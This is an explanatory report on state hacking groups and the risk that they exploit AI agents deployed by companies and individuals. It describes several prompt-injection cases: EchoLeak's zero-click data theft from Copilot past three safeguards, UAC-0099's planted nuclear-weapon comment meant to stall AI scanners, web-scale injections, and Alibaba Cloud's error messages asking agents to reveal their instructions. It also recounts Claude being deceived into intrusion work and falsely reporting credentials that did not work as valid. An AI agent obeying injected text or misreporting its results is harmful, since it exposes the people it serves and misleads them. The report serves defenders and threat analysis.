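# How state hackers could exploit deployed AI agents

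## What are state intrusion campaigns and deployed AI agents?

A state intrusion campaign is a sustained effort by hackers working for a government to get into the computer systems of chosen organisations or people, and usually to stay there unnoticed. Security firms call the teams behind these campaigns advanced persistent threats, or APTs. A state group is any hacking team that a government or a security firm attributes to a state. An AI agent is a language model (software trained to continue text, like the models behind chatbots) that can act through tools such as email, files, a browser or a terminal. Companies and individuals now give agents work that used to require a person with a login. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can approve its owner's payments is an obvious target for intruders, and state groups have more time and money than most to spend learning how to influence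 it.

### State groups and what they want

Most criminal hackers want money quickly. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to collect a ransom, so it gains little from months of hiding. Many gangs buy access from specialists in break-ins. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-over to a second gang was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022 (Kutscher, 2026).

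Espionage intrusions usually stay hidden longer than others, because a spy loses the source once the victim notices. Mandiant measures "dwell time", the days between an intruder's arrival and the victim's discovery of it. The median across its 2025 investigations was 14 days, but it was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that attackers plant on network appliances too small to run security software, lasted nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they have lost the record of how the intruder got in. These figures cover only intrusions that were eventually found, so they probably understate how long intruders go unnoticed.

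State groups also choose specific targets and pursue them for longer than most criminals would. In July 2026, the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) accused Unit 61240 of the FSB, Russia's security service, of targeting the email accounts of France's armed forces ministry since 2017. The unit built on Turla, a set of tools and methods that ANSSI (2026), the French cybersecurity agency, traces to at least 2004.

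A state group's budget shows mostly in its tools. Espionage groups have traditionally built their own malware, used it until defenders learned to recognise it, and then built more, which takes salaried programmers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues that AI has closed much of this gap, since lone individuals now run campaigns that a year earlier would have needed a skilled team. The security firm ESET's *APT Activity Report April 2026* (2026) is more reserved. It found state groups using AI to speed up laborious tasks, but ESET had "not noticed AI substantially reshaping the APT landscape" and still saw people carrying out intrusions by hand. Anthropic sees what happens on its own service, while ESET sees what reaches the machines it protects and concedes that it could be missing some automation. State groups' advantages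 in patience and choice of target look more likely to last than their advantage in skill.

State hackers' aims vary by country. Over the six months to September 2026, ESET saw China-aligned groups collecting intelligence mainly on governments, and another cluster of activity targeting Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Sabotage is rarer but much more visible. In October 2026, hackers disabled refrigeration at around 700 French grocery stores, causing at least 15 fires, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). Unlike the others, North Korea's groups also steal to fund the state. They "probably stole $2 billion" in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to a US intelligence estimate reported in New Kerala's *US Intel Warns*.

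### How anyone knows who did it

Attribution means working out who carried out an intrusion and on whose behalf. Investigators compare the malware, servers and choice of victims with those of earlier cases. Governments can also use informants and intercepted communications, but they seldom publish this evidence. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) also counts history and geopolitics as evidence, and argues that victims are always left with some factual uncertainty. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, a standard paper on the subject, Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a way of reducing uncertainty that is both political and technical.

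The refrigerator attacks show how narrow a firm attribution can be. Satter and Stargardter (2026) reported in *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks* that France's cybersecurity agency, military cyber command and two intelligence services jointly blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that officials promised consequences for Iran. But Uren (2026) points out in *Iranian Hacks With Russian Characteristics* that the accusation covered only the French shops hit on 11 and 12 October. It did not cover the freezer failures at US military stores in August or the further wave of attacks in early November, which reached more than 115 shops in six other European countries. Uren had also thought that the attacks "felt very Russian", which illustrates the risk of attributing attacks by their style.

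Governments rarely say publicly how confident they are in these judgements. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found only a few instances in the countries it studied. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said a White House accusation meant "100 percent" confidence, as quoted in SC Media's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*. Joyce was an official vouching for official work, which outsiders can seldom check. Still, a government that names a military unit and summons an ambassador has a lot to lose if it is wrong.

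Companies usually make weaker claims about who is behind an attack. ESET uses the label "China-aligned", which doesn't specify who pays the hackers. Anthropic calls its attribution of one 2026 campaign "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. These are informed judgements, and people who repeat them should keep the hedges. Anthropic adds that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, so a sophisticated attack on an AI agent is only weak evidence of state involvement, which a crude attack doesn't rule out either.

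### A shared vocabulary for intrusions

Defenders use ATT&CK, a free public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, to describe what intruders do. MITRE bases it on real-world observations and open research (MITRE, 2019). The catalogue separates an intruder's reasons for doing something, called tactics, from the ways of doing it, called techniques. It currently lists 15 tactics, from reconnaissance to destroying or manipulating the victim's systems.

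Two of the terms that matter most for agents are initial access and persistence, both of which are ATT&CK tactics. Initial access is the step in which an intruder first gets into a victim's systems, for instance through a deceptive email or an unpatched server. Persistence means keeping that access despite restarts and password changes.

Living off the land (LOTL) means using the victim's existing software and permissions instead of malware. This leaves little foreign code to detect, and the intruder's activity resembles ordinary administration. The approach can serve several tactics. *Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, reports that Chinese and Russian state groups use it to maintain access to critical infrastructure.

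Supply-chain compromise means reaching victims through software or services they trust. ATT&CK treats it as a technique, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise* covers tampering at any stage before the customer receives the product, including tampering with source code and update systems. It is usually a form of initial access, and the European Space Agency's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2022), an adaptation for spacecraft, classifies it that way.

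The ATT&CK catalogue grew out of intrusions run by people, and it has gaps in its coverage of AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity to ATT&CK. All 13,873 observations fitted an existing entry. But the most dangerous users stood out because they had software that let a model chain the stages of an intrusion together and decide for itself what to do next, and ATT&CK had no entry for that.

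### What an agent consists of

*What is a Baseline?*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), lists four components that agents typically share: a model, instructions, tools and memory. For security purposes, counting credentials, connectors and add-on skills separately helps because an intruder can attack each of them.

Two ordinary agents will serve as examples. The first is an enterprise agent, which an organisation runs with access to its own data and systems. It handles purchasing for a mid-sized company, corresponding with suppliers, looking up contracts and approving routine payments. This example comes from a hypothetical case in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The second is a personal agent, which an individual runs with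 access to their own accounts and devices. It sorts a freelance consultant's email, manages their calendar and books their travel.

Suppose a supplier emails the company about a late invoice. The software around the model combines the company's standing instructions (such as "query any invoice above the agreed price"), the supplier's email, and any notes from earlier work that seem relevant into a single text. Those notes are the agent's memory, which carries information from one session to the next. The model processes the text and produces a request to use a tool, such as one that opens the contract. The software carries out the request and adds the contract to the text, and the model produces its next step. This repeats until the invoice is settled or the agent refers it to a person.

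All of this requires credentials, the keys or tokens that prove to the payment system that the agent may use it. Anyone who steals them can pose as the agent. Connectors link the agent to outside services such as the mail server or the contract archive, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent uses to do a particular job. The consultant might install an expense-filing skill written by a stranger.

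The harm a hijacked agent can do depends heavily on the permissions its owner has given it. The six agencies describe organisations that grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, such as by letting a calendar bot see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In their purchasing example, an attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs record this as normal activity by a trusted agent.

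### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The name recalls SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers learned to stop this with "parameterised queries", which fix the command in advance and leave a slot for the visitor's text. The database never executes anything in the slot.

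Language models have no such slot. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) from all the tokens so far. The company's instructions and the supplier's email arrive in the same stream. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give priority to the right ones, which lowers the odds of an attack working. But the model then only tends to respect the boundary, whereas the database always enforces it. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

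In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the manipulative text. This form drew attention in September 2022, and the worst result was often a chatbot producing something its makers had forbidden. Indirect prompt injection, which emerged in 2023, places the text in content the agent fetches, such as an email or a web page. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) observes that this makes the user the victim rather than the attacker. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system approves it. The text might reach the purchasing agent in an invoice, or the consultant's assistant in a calendar invitation. Images and audio can also contain instructions, and a single poisoned page can reach every user whose agent retrieves it.

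Models refuse many harmful requests, so an attacker who gets text in front of the model may still have to overcome a refusal. Brodt and colleagues count this step, known as jailbreaking, as a separate stage. They also note that an attacker may not need to jailbreak the model if the injected request is for something the agent does every day. A purchasing agent, for example, would not normally refuse to approve an invoice.

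David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher privileges on their behalf. On this view, an agent's designer should assume that an attacker who controls what the agent reads may be able to use any of its tools. This is a sensible assumption against an opponent who can keep trying, even if it sounds pessimistic for a well-trained model.

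### Three kinds of "AI attack"

News reports use phrases like "AI cyberattack" for at least three different things, and the remedies differ.

Hackers can use AI for their own work, even against victims who don't run any AI. In a state campaign that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Another example is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

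Hackers can also attack the AI developer. One method is distillation, or collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, with traffic peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Distillation harms the developer first, while the purchasing department's agent keeps working as before.

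The rest of this report covers the remaining possibility, that hackers abuse an agent the victim runs. They can then do damage with whatever permissions the victim has given the agent. Prompt injection is one way to do this, but malware already on the victim's machine can also give the agent orders directly, without a poisoned document. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a password-stealing program found in real intrusions, which looks for AI command-line tools on a machine it has infected and uses them to search for configuration files.

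Some cases are close to the boundary between hackers using AI for their own work and hackers exploiting an agent that someone else has deployed. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole companies' keys to AI services, and used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This case is the first kind, because the key gave them a model at someone else's expense. If they had taken over an agent already connected to the company's mail and files, they would have had its access too.

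## What have state hackers been seen doing with AI agents?

So far, state hackers have mostly used their own agents. In nearly all the state cases that Anthropic and Google have described, the hackers used an AI model to attack victims who might have had no AI at all. There is little public evidence of state groups turning a victim's own agent against it. The clearest case is the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft, and Binance said the intruders hijacked an AI tool. This section also covers the other cases, partly because they are easily mistaken for evidence that state hackers are hijacking their victims' agents.

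### Claude Code in a Chinese espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic described the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, and labelled it GTG-1002. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

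The operators wrote software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to many copies of Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The human operators chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

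Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but people still chose the victims and decided what to steal. Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which presumably used up some of the time they had saved.

None of this depended on the victims running AI. The hackers controlled the accounts, instructed Claude as ordinary users, and got into networks through software flaws and stolen credentials. They deceived Claude into doing work for them, but the deception itself gave them no access to anything that belonged to a victim. The remedies also differed from those for a hijacked agent. Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection of misuse, while the targets needed to patch their servers and protect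 their passwords, as they would against any intruder.

### Google's reports of February and May 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a series of reports on other hackers, including those who misuse Google's Gemini models. In November 2025, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a new phase in which hackers were deploying malware with AI built in, some of which could change its behaviour while running.

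The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that state groups were misusing Gemini, but that Google had "not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products" by them. This is reassuring but narrower than it sounds. The statement introduces a discussion of distillation, which Google had seen from private companies and researchers, and when Google repeats the point later, it mentions only attacks on frontier models during 2025. If a state group had slipped instructions to an agent that a company had built on Gemini and connected to its email, Google might not have noticed, or might not have counted it as a direct attack on a product.

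The state hackers in the February edition all used AI as a tool for their attacks. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and used it to devise a persona the target might respond to. A North Korean group that impersonates recruiters researched job roles and salaries at defence companies. The Chinese group APT31 posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in specific American targets. Google concluded that no state group had achieved a breakthrough that changed the overall threat.

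Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for May covered AI as a tool and AI as a target separately. Nearly all the state groups were in the part on AI as a tool, and some had moved on from asking a chatbot for help. A suspected Chinese group used two ready-made agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code that exploited them. Hackers linked to Russia attacked Ukrainian organisations with malware that a model had padded with harmless code, including 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

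In the part on AI as a target, Google reported that frontier models remained hard to compromise and that the weak points were the components around them, such as connectors, skills and open-source libraries. Google had seen people distributing malicious skills for OpenClaw, a personal agent that gets extensive access to its owner's computer, and it described a series of supply-chain compromises by the criminal group UNC6780. It also warned that an intruder who got into an organisation's AI systems could use its models and tools to find and steal sensitive information and move deeper into the network. That is close to what an intruder might do with the purchasing agent, but Google presented it as a possibility. The closest real cases it reported were the work of criminals or of people it did not name.

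### Text planted to stall an AI scanner

In September 2026, a state-aligned group was found to have aimed text at someone else's AI. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) relays findings ESET posted about UAC-0099, a group that has targeted transport and energy.

The group was attacking a target in Ukraine with a malicious script, a short program written to download more malware. It had put a comment in the script asking for help with making a nuclear weapon. Computers skip comments when they run a program, but language models read them. Defenders can use these models to examine suspicious files, and the models' makers train them to refuse such requests. According to ESET, the comment was meant to draw the model's attention to the dangerous subject so that it would stop before analysing the rest of the file.

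It is unclear whether this ever worked. The Hacker News reports the trick's aim but not its result, and ESET evidently managed to analyse the script. Criminals had tried something similar in June 2026, in a wave of poisoned software packages. The security firm Socket said such text could make a badly designed scanner refuse the file or misjudge it. Scanners were most at risk if they fed the beginning of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted, so marking it is part of the remedy. Scanners should also never treat a refusal as a clean result. They could reasonably treat one as a warning, since legitimate software has little reason to include a request for help with a bomb.

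This was indirect prompt injection against AI that defenders run, so it counts as abuse of a deployed system. It is a mild example because UAC-0099 wanted the model to do nothing. The group didn't try to use the scanner's credentials, and the most it could gain was a better chance of going undetected. The case still matters because the group had thought about which AI systems would read its files and had written text for them, which is how anyone hoping to hijack a purchasing agent would also have to start.

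### From September 2026 onwards

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, the main change in Google's next edition, published on 8 September, was that hackers had begun to pursue AI assets for their own sake. Most of the examples were criminal. The state example was UNC6508, a Chinese group that sought proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. This is closest to an attack on AI developers, although the victims went well beyond AI companies. Extortion gangs were also stealing companies' prompts, skills and models. A spy who obtained that material would know a good deal about how to mislead the company's agent, but the thieves in Google's cases wanted ransom.

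The other state groups in the September edition were still using AI for their own work. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, one Chinese group used language models to profile important targets, write malware and solve problems after breaking in, and a North Korean group used AI throughout its cryptocurrency thefts. SecurityWeek also cites the US agency CISA's account of Chinese distillation attacks on American AI companies, in which the developer is again the victim.

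Anthropic's report of the same month gives the fullest public account of a state espionage group using agents. It covers the campaign that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, in which agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. It stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system from one maker, then spent several days taking it apart. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used their systems to direct guests to malware. Microsoft had described this delivery method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch, so Anthropic isn't the only source for that part. The hackers intervened mainly to revise the skills their agents followed.

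Even this group got in by fairly familiar methods, mainly a form of phishing that abuses the legitimate sign-in process for cloud email. According to Anthropic, the victims' weak points were people, passwords and hotel networks, and AI made it easier to attack all of them at once.

It is less clear whether a state was behind another case in the report. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign governments. They used 13 AI agents, running on a schedule, to collect public material such as US military web pages. Anthropic calls this espionage and says the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name a sponsor. When the operators carried out intrusions by hand, they concentrated on victims inside China, which would be an odd priority for a foreign intelligence service. They may have been contractors, or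 students hoping to become contractors.

The report's clearest example of hackers abusing a victim's own AI system involves criminals rather than state hackers. A Russian-speaking group that had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial technology companies planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, a closed-off environment for running tests. This gave the group the credentials stored there, including the vendor's production keys for several AI services. The group then tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Anthropic advises protecting AI keys and agent integrations as carefully as any production credentials. The injected instructions would have gained the group much less if the sandbox had held no valuable keys.

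In November, Google announced what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. In September, eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* had reported that Google had not yet seen one. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system compared widely used software before and after each security update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, and attacked machines that were still vulnerable. The victims appear to have been French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or state, and it attributed the attack to Russian speakers based on comments in the code. Otto also mentions a group linked to China that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Both are further cases of attackers using AI as a tool.

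### What the public record would miss

Most of this evidence comes from companies that look for attackers among their own customers. Anthropic finds accounts that appear to be used for hacking, studies them and bans them. This works well when the hacker uses Claude directly, but much less well when the hacker emails an invoice containing injected text to a company whose agent runs on Claude, because the text then arrives through an honest customer's account. The evidence would therefore include more cases of hackers using AI as a tool than of hackers attacking deployed agents, even if both were equally common.

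Attackers can also avoid being seen by any one company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers because Anthropic monitors its own models. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google found others stealing access to paid AI services and cloud computing, which lets them hide behind somebody else's account. Companies' accounts of what attackers are doing can differ widely. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not yet seen evidence of hackers using agentic AI capabilities in the wild, three months after Anthropic had published its account of the Claude Code campaign. Google may have meant only tools that criminals advertise to one another, but a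 reader who relied on Google alone would have had the wrong impression.

To show that a payment came from a hijacked agent, an investigator needs the text the model was reading when it requested the payment. If the log records only the payment, the trusted agent will appear to have been working normally, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's purchasing example. Many organisations will also have deleted their logs by the time they discover a spy, so some companies that have lost data through an agent will be unable to find out how.

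Organisations that discover an attack may not disclose it. Anthropic did not name the roughly 30 targets of the Claude Code campaign, and Google did not name the Japanese firm. There are good reasons to withhold names, but doing so prevents outsiders from questioning the victims or checking how the intruders got in.

The companies that publish these reports also sell AI products, which is a reason to be careful with words like "first" and "unprecedented". Google accompanied its November findings with *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that presents the shift to autonomous attacks together with Google's own AI defence product. Anthropic ended its account of the 2025 campaign by arguing that defenders need models like Claude. But Google and Anthropic also sell the models that other companies build agents on. A report that spies had hijacked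 customers' agents would hurt that business, so the two companies may well have an interest in saying less about such hijackings rather than exaggerating them.

None of the espionage campaigns above involved taking over a victim's agent, as far as Anthropic and Google have reported. How strongly this suggests that no such operation took place depends on how likely one would have been to become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that at least one espionage group hijacked a company's agent during 2026. If a hijacking had an 80 percent chance of becoming public by now, the lack of a report should lower their estimate to about 17 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance, their estimate should barely move, to about 47 percent. These numbers are invented, but 10 percent seems closer to the truth for a patient group with one well-chosen target. Mandiant found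 that espionage intrusions stay hidden for a median of 122 days, and one that began on 1 September 2026 and lasted that long would be discovered around New Year.

The first number is a better guide to large, noisy campaigns. The criminals who attacked 30 AI companies in four days got caught, and a state group that tried the same thing against hundreds of purchasing agents probably would be too. Victims also tend to notice thefts because the money is gone, which may be why the clearest state case so far is a robbery. We can fairly conclude that state groups were not hijacking agents on a large scale by late 2026, but we can be much less sure that no spy had done it quietly.

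State hackers may have had little need to exploit AI agents, so it would also be wrong to treat the shortage of cases as a sign of how well they are hiding. Phishing, weak passwords and unpatched servers still get them into government ministries, and they could lose a source they had spent months acquiring if an agent misbehaved in front of its owner. They will have more reason to exploit agents as companies give agents more access and the older methods become harder to use.

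## How could prompt injection give an intruder a first foothold?

Many state campaigns begin with targeted phishing, in which a message tricks a chosen person into giving something away. The hackers whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard got in mainly this way, and APT42 used Gemini to invent a persona that its target might trust. Indirect prompt injection starts similarly, with an intruder sending text and waiting for an AI agent to act on it. The security firm Forcepoint likens it to phishing "aimed at the model instead of a person". The comparison fits how the text arrives, but the two attacks differ in who has to make a mistake and in what the intruder gains.

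A phisher who wants the purchasing department's files has to fool an employee, who may notice an odd tone or ring the supplier to check. If an agent handles the supplier's emails, the intruder has to fool the model instead, and perhaps no employee ever reads the message. Unlike with an employee, the intruder can also practise on the same model beforehand, because it is probably on sale to anyone. This practice has limits because the intruder doesn't know the company's standing instructions, filters or connected tools, which is one reason a spy would want the prompts and skills that extortion gangs have been stealing.

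Phishing needs an employee to do something, such as open a link, type a password or approve a sign-in, whereas an injected instruction can take effect as soon as the agent reads it during ordinary work. If a company requires the agent to get a person's approval before paying anyone, the intruder has to fool both the agent and the approver. This is harder, although someone who approves forty routine invoices a day may not look closely at the next one.

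A successful prompt injection usually gives an intruder less than a stolen password does. The password works from the intruder's own computer, at any hour, until someone cancels it. The injection gives only partial control over one stretch of the agent's work, and the intruder may never see what the agent found unless the agent can send it out. It becomes a proper foothold when the agent can reach something the intruder can reuse. The Russian-speaking criminals who planted instructions in an AI vendor's test environment came away with production keys, which they could use like any stolen password. A spy who only wants to read one negotiating file wouldn't need a foothold, because the agent would only have to leak it once.

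### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It is the best-documented case of an email containing a prompt injection getting confidential data out of a widely used agent. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, built a working attack as a demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs what the attack needed and why Microsoft's safeguards failed.

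The attacker only had to get an email delivered to an employee who used Copilot. They didn't need an account at the target company or a way to query Copilot themselves. The email contained text that looked like normal business and no malware. Copilot could read that employee's emails and any file the employee could open. When the employee later asked for something, such as a project summary, Copilot searched this material for anything relevant. If the search brought up the attacker's email, it went into the same stream of text as the company's confidential documents.

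The model could then follow the email's instructions, pick out sensitive details and write an answer that made the employee's software contact an outside server. That contact sent the details out of the company as soon as the answer appeared on the screen. Security researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. The employee did have to use Copilot, and Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email, so the attacker couldn't choose when the attack happened.

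The attack got past three safeguards that Microsoft had put in place for Copilot. One looked for injected instructions in incoming text, another removed outside links from answers, and a third stopped the software from loading content from unapproved sites. At most, the employee would have noticed what looked like a broken image.

Anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee might have leaked, so the finance director's Copilot would have been a much better target than a trainee's. But Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, and the attacker would have gained information but no lasting access. In ATT&CK's terms, EchoLeak goes almost directly to collecting and exfiltrating data, skipping most of the steps at which defenders normally hope to catch an intruder.

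Microsoft had begun repairs by April 2025 and completed the fix in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is true in that the product was real and widely used, but it doesn't mean that anyone lost data.

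Their main recommendation is to separate outsiders' emails from internal documents when the model assembles an answer. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. This makes the attack harder but also makes Copilot less useful, since people often want outside messages summarised.

Fixing EchoLeak closed only one route. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams demonstrated four different attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026. The targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, and one of the attacks poisoned an agent's memory. Constantin traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

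### Injected text on the open web

Several groups have searched the public web for prompt injection attempts outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest published count. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 known phrases. Reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that merely discuss prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Data from two services that scan internet-facing machines brought the total to 15,387.

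Most of these injections had aims unrelated to espionage. About 4,000 tried to keep AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 tried to make AI visitors reveal themselves, and 1,500 tried to improve somebody's reputation. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed four fifths of the injections on their own sites. To test whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise affected pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models complied up to 8 percent of the time when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its original structure, which presumably helps a model tell the article from the hidden parts.

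Google published a similar search in April 2026, covering several monthly editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for popular injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each one looked out of place, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to steer AI summaries, and businesses trying to get assistants to recommend them. A small number of pages aimed to steal data, and others to delete the reader's files, but Google thought most were the work of individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or a few thousand.

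Two security firms published much more alarming accounts based on smaller collections. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases from its own monitoring data and rated three critical, five high, two medium and two low in severity. But the ratings are based on the instructions in the text, regardless of whether an agent would have followed them. One critical case is a single line on a web page with an instruction to delete a database, which matters only if an agent with the right permissions reads the line and obeys it. Across Unit 42's wider data, the most common aim, at 28.6 percent, was to make the model produce irrelevant output.

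Unit 42's most elaborate find was a scam advertisement from December 2025. Its creator had put 24 separate injections on one page, hoping that an AI system for reviewing advertisements would approve it. Unlike most of the pranksters, this person clearly expected a particular kind of agent and had worked to fool it. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad checker.

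The other collection, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten cases from April 2026, which Forcepoint found by monitoring live sites for four stock phrases. They range from a request for a poem about corn to an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. The PayPal case is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two firms' totals would count it twice. Sewani classes another case as theft of access keys, but it mentions a "flag", the usual word for the prize in a hacking contest, and may be part of a puzzle. Sewani takes the similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found the same repetition on a larger scale, where 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of cases, but people copying a joke would produce that pattern too.

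None of these four searches found a victim whose agent had obeyed one of the pages. Criminals seem to have become more serious since. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported that the security firm Zscaler had documented two real campaigns. One was a payment scam that posed as software documentation, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

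However, web searches are a poor way to find state groups. At least three of the four searches relied on phrases that researchers already knew, which a careful attacker would avoid. The two archive studies also couldn't cover private email, which is how EchoLeak would have arrived. A state group that wanted one company's contracts would have little reason to put its instructions on a public page when it could email them to the company.

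### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

In December 2026, injected text turned up in error messages from Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud provider. A developer had been using the company's official command-line tool through an AI agent for about an hour of normal work when ordinary queries began returning a long block of English text for the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text requested the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's name, model, task, instructions, limits and permitted tools.

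Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the messages. It said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests from the user's agent. The company said it meant to distinguish suspicious traffic from ordinary use and would have used the information only for security. It promised to use countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

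This account doesn't explain why the developer could later produce the message with a single request, as long as the request was labelled as coming from the official tool. The earlier hour of heavy use might have had a lasting effect on his setup, but nobody has established that, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The developer handed over none of the information, and there is no sign that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any.

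Nobody has shown that a state was involved. Alibaba is a Chinese company, and Anthropic has separately accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of distilling Claude, but neither fact is evidence that an intelligence service wanted these prompts. Clumsy abuse prevention seems enough to explain what happened.

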